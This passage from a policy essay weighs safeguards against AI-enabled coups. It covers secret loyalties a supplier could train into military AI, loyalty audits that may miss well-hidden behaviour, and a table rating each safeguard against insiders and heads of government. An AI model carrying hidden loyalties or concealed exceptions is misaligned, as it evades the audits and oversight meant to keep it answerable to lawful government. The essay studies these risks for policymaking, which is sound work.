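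A more troubling objection is that the company that trains the AI would in practice decide what counts as an illegal order. The company could add a hidden exception for its own allies, which would itself be a secret loyalty. It could train the army's AI to treat an elected government's orders as illegal, so that the AI would refuse to defend that government against a coup. Lawmakers could lower this risk by publishing the list of forbidden acts and having outside experts test models from several suppliers against that list, but some risk would remain because current tests often miss well-hidden behaviour.

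Davidson and colleagues warn that a powerful head of state could also press for military AI that puts their commands first, "despite nominal legal constraints". If the model refused their orders, the plot would again depend on human cooperation, because retraining it would take engineers, who might object or expose the plan. Engineers could make such a plot harder by designing weapons that run only software approved by two separate bodies, one of them answerable to parliament, but no army is known to have such a system.

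### Reasons to keep the exclusions broad

Governments have good reasons for keeping civilian regulators away from military AI, and the most familiar is secrecy. A risk assessment of a targeting system would describe when the system fails, which an enemy would want to know. The need for secrecy is a strong argument against public registers and published reports, but a much weaker one against inspectors with security clearance.

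Reviews could also slow the military down. Vincent reports that defence officials argue AI must speed up their decisions against opposing forces. Drone software may need an update every few days in a war, and a month-long review could lead to deaths. Lawmakers could allow for this by approving a system's general limits in advance and letting the army update it within them. Coons's office describes human oversight as a basis for faster adoption, because commanders will use AI more confidently if someone has tested it. This is plausible for unreliable systems, but the added confidence probably would not make up for every delay that a review caused.

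Competition with rival states is a serious argument against limits on weapons but a poor one against limits on domestic use. If China fields autonomous weapons that the United States has banned, American soldiers may have to fight against them without having their own. But China gains no military advantage if the US Army cannot use AI to follow Americans to a protest. Limits on domestic use are the most relevant to a coup, and they are also among those that would weaken the military least in a war.

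Legislatures know little about the technology. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Schiff's bill shows how easily a draft can go wrong, because its exceptions contradict its broad bans. But armed forces are also buying systems they don't fully understand, so legislatures' limited expertise is a better reason to hire technical staff than to avoid legislating.

The most important objection is that a regulator with power over an army's AI could be used for political ends. A president could appoint a loyalist who approves only suppliers that support the government. A regulator loyal to the opposition could obstruct a lawful war, or switch off the AI of units defending the capital against a coup. Politics already interferes with military legislation. The dispute over Iran, for example, held up a defence bill containing many rules unrelated to Iran.

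This objection is much stronger against some powers than others. A body that can disable weapons would be far more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it than one that can only inspect, keep records and inform the legislature. Congress's power to approve new kinds of weapons is also fairly safe, because no single official controls it and a refusal leaves the army with the equipment it already has.

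### Which safeguards would work against a head of government

| Proposal | Against a general or company insider | Against the head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Court review of the exclusion | Helps if the plot needs long surveillance | Weak, because the government can act without applying |
| Model duties for every customer | Good, if detection methods improve | Partial, because the government can retrain the model |
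| Loyalty audits | Good, if detection methods improve | Weak, because open obedience passes |
| Several suppliers | Good against a company insider | Partial, if some suppliers can refuse to help |
| Reviews inside the defence ministry | Good against officers below the minister | Weak, because the reviewers work for the government |
| Legislature's approval of each weapon | Good | Good before weapons enter service, weak afterwards |
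| Inspectors who work for the legislature | Good | Partial, because they can warn but not stop anyone |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Good, if the plotters cannot alter it | Potentially good, but only if the government cannot alter it either |

Only the last two could still have an effect on the day of a self-coup, and the inspectors might have little. The legislature's approval would matter earlier, by limiting the weapons available to a president. It would work best before the army came to depend on a system, since a parliament is unlikely to vote to disarm its own troops.

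Having several suppliers would help most if they were willing to lose the government's business. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much a company can lose by refusing. A law could protect a company that refused to support a plainly illegal act, but the company often would not know what the army was doing on a classified network, and so would not know when to refuse.

A leader who entrenches their power gradually is harder to stop with any of these measures. A government with a majority as large as Viktor Orbán's in Hungary could lawfully repeal the weapons vote, appoint new inspectors and shorten the list of orders that AI must refuse. Lawmakers can slow such changes by requiring a larger majority to pass them or a delay before they take effect, so that voters and courts have time to respond.
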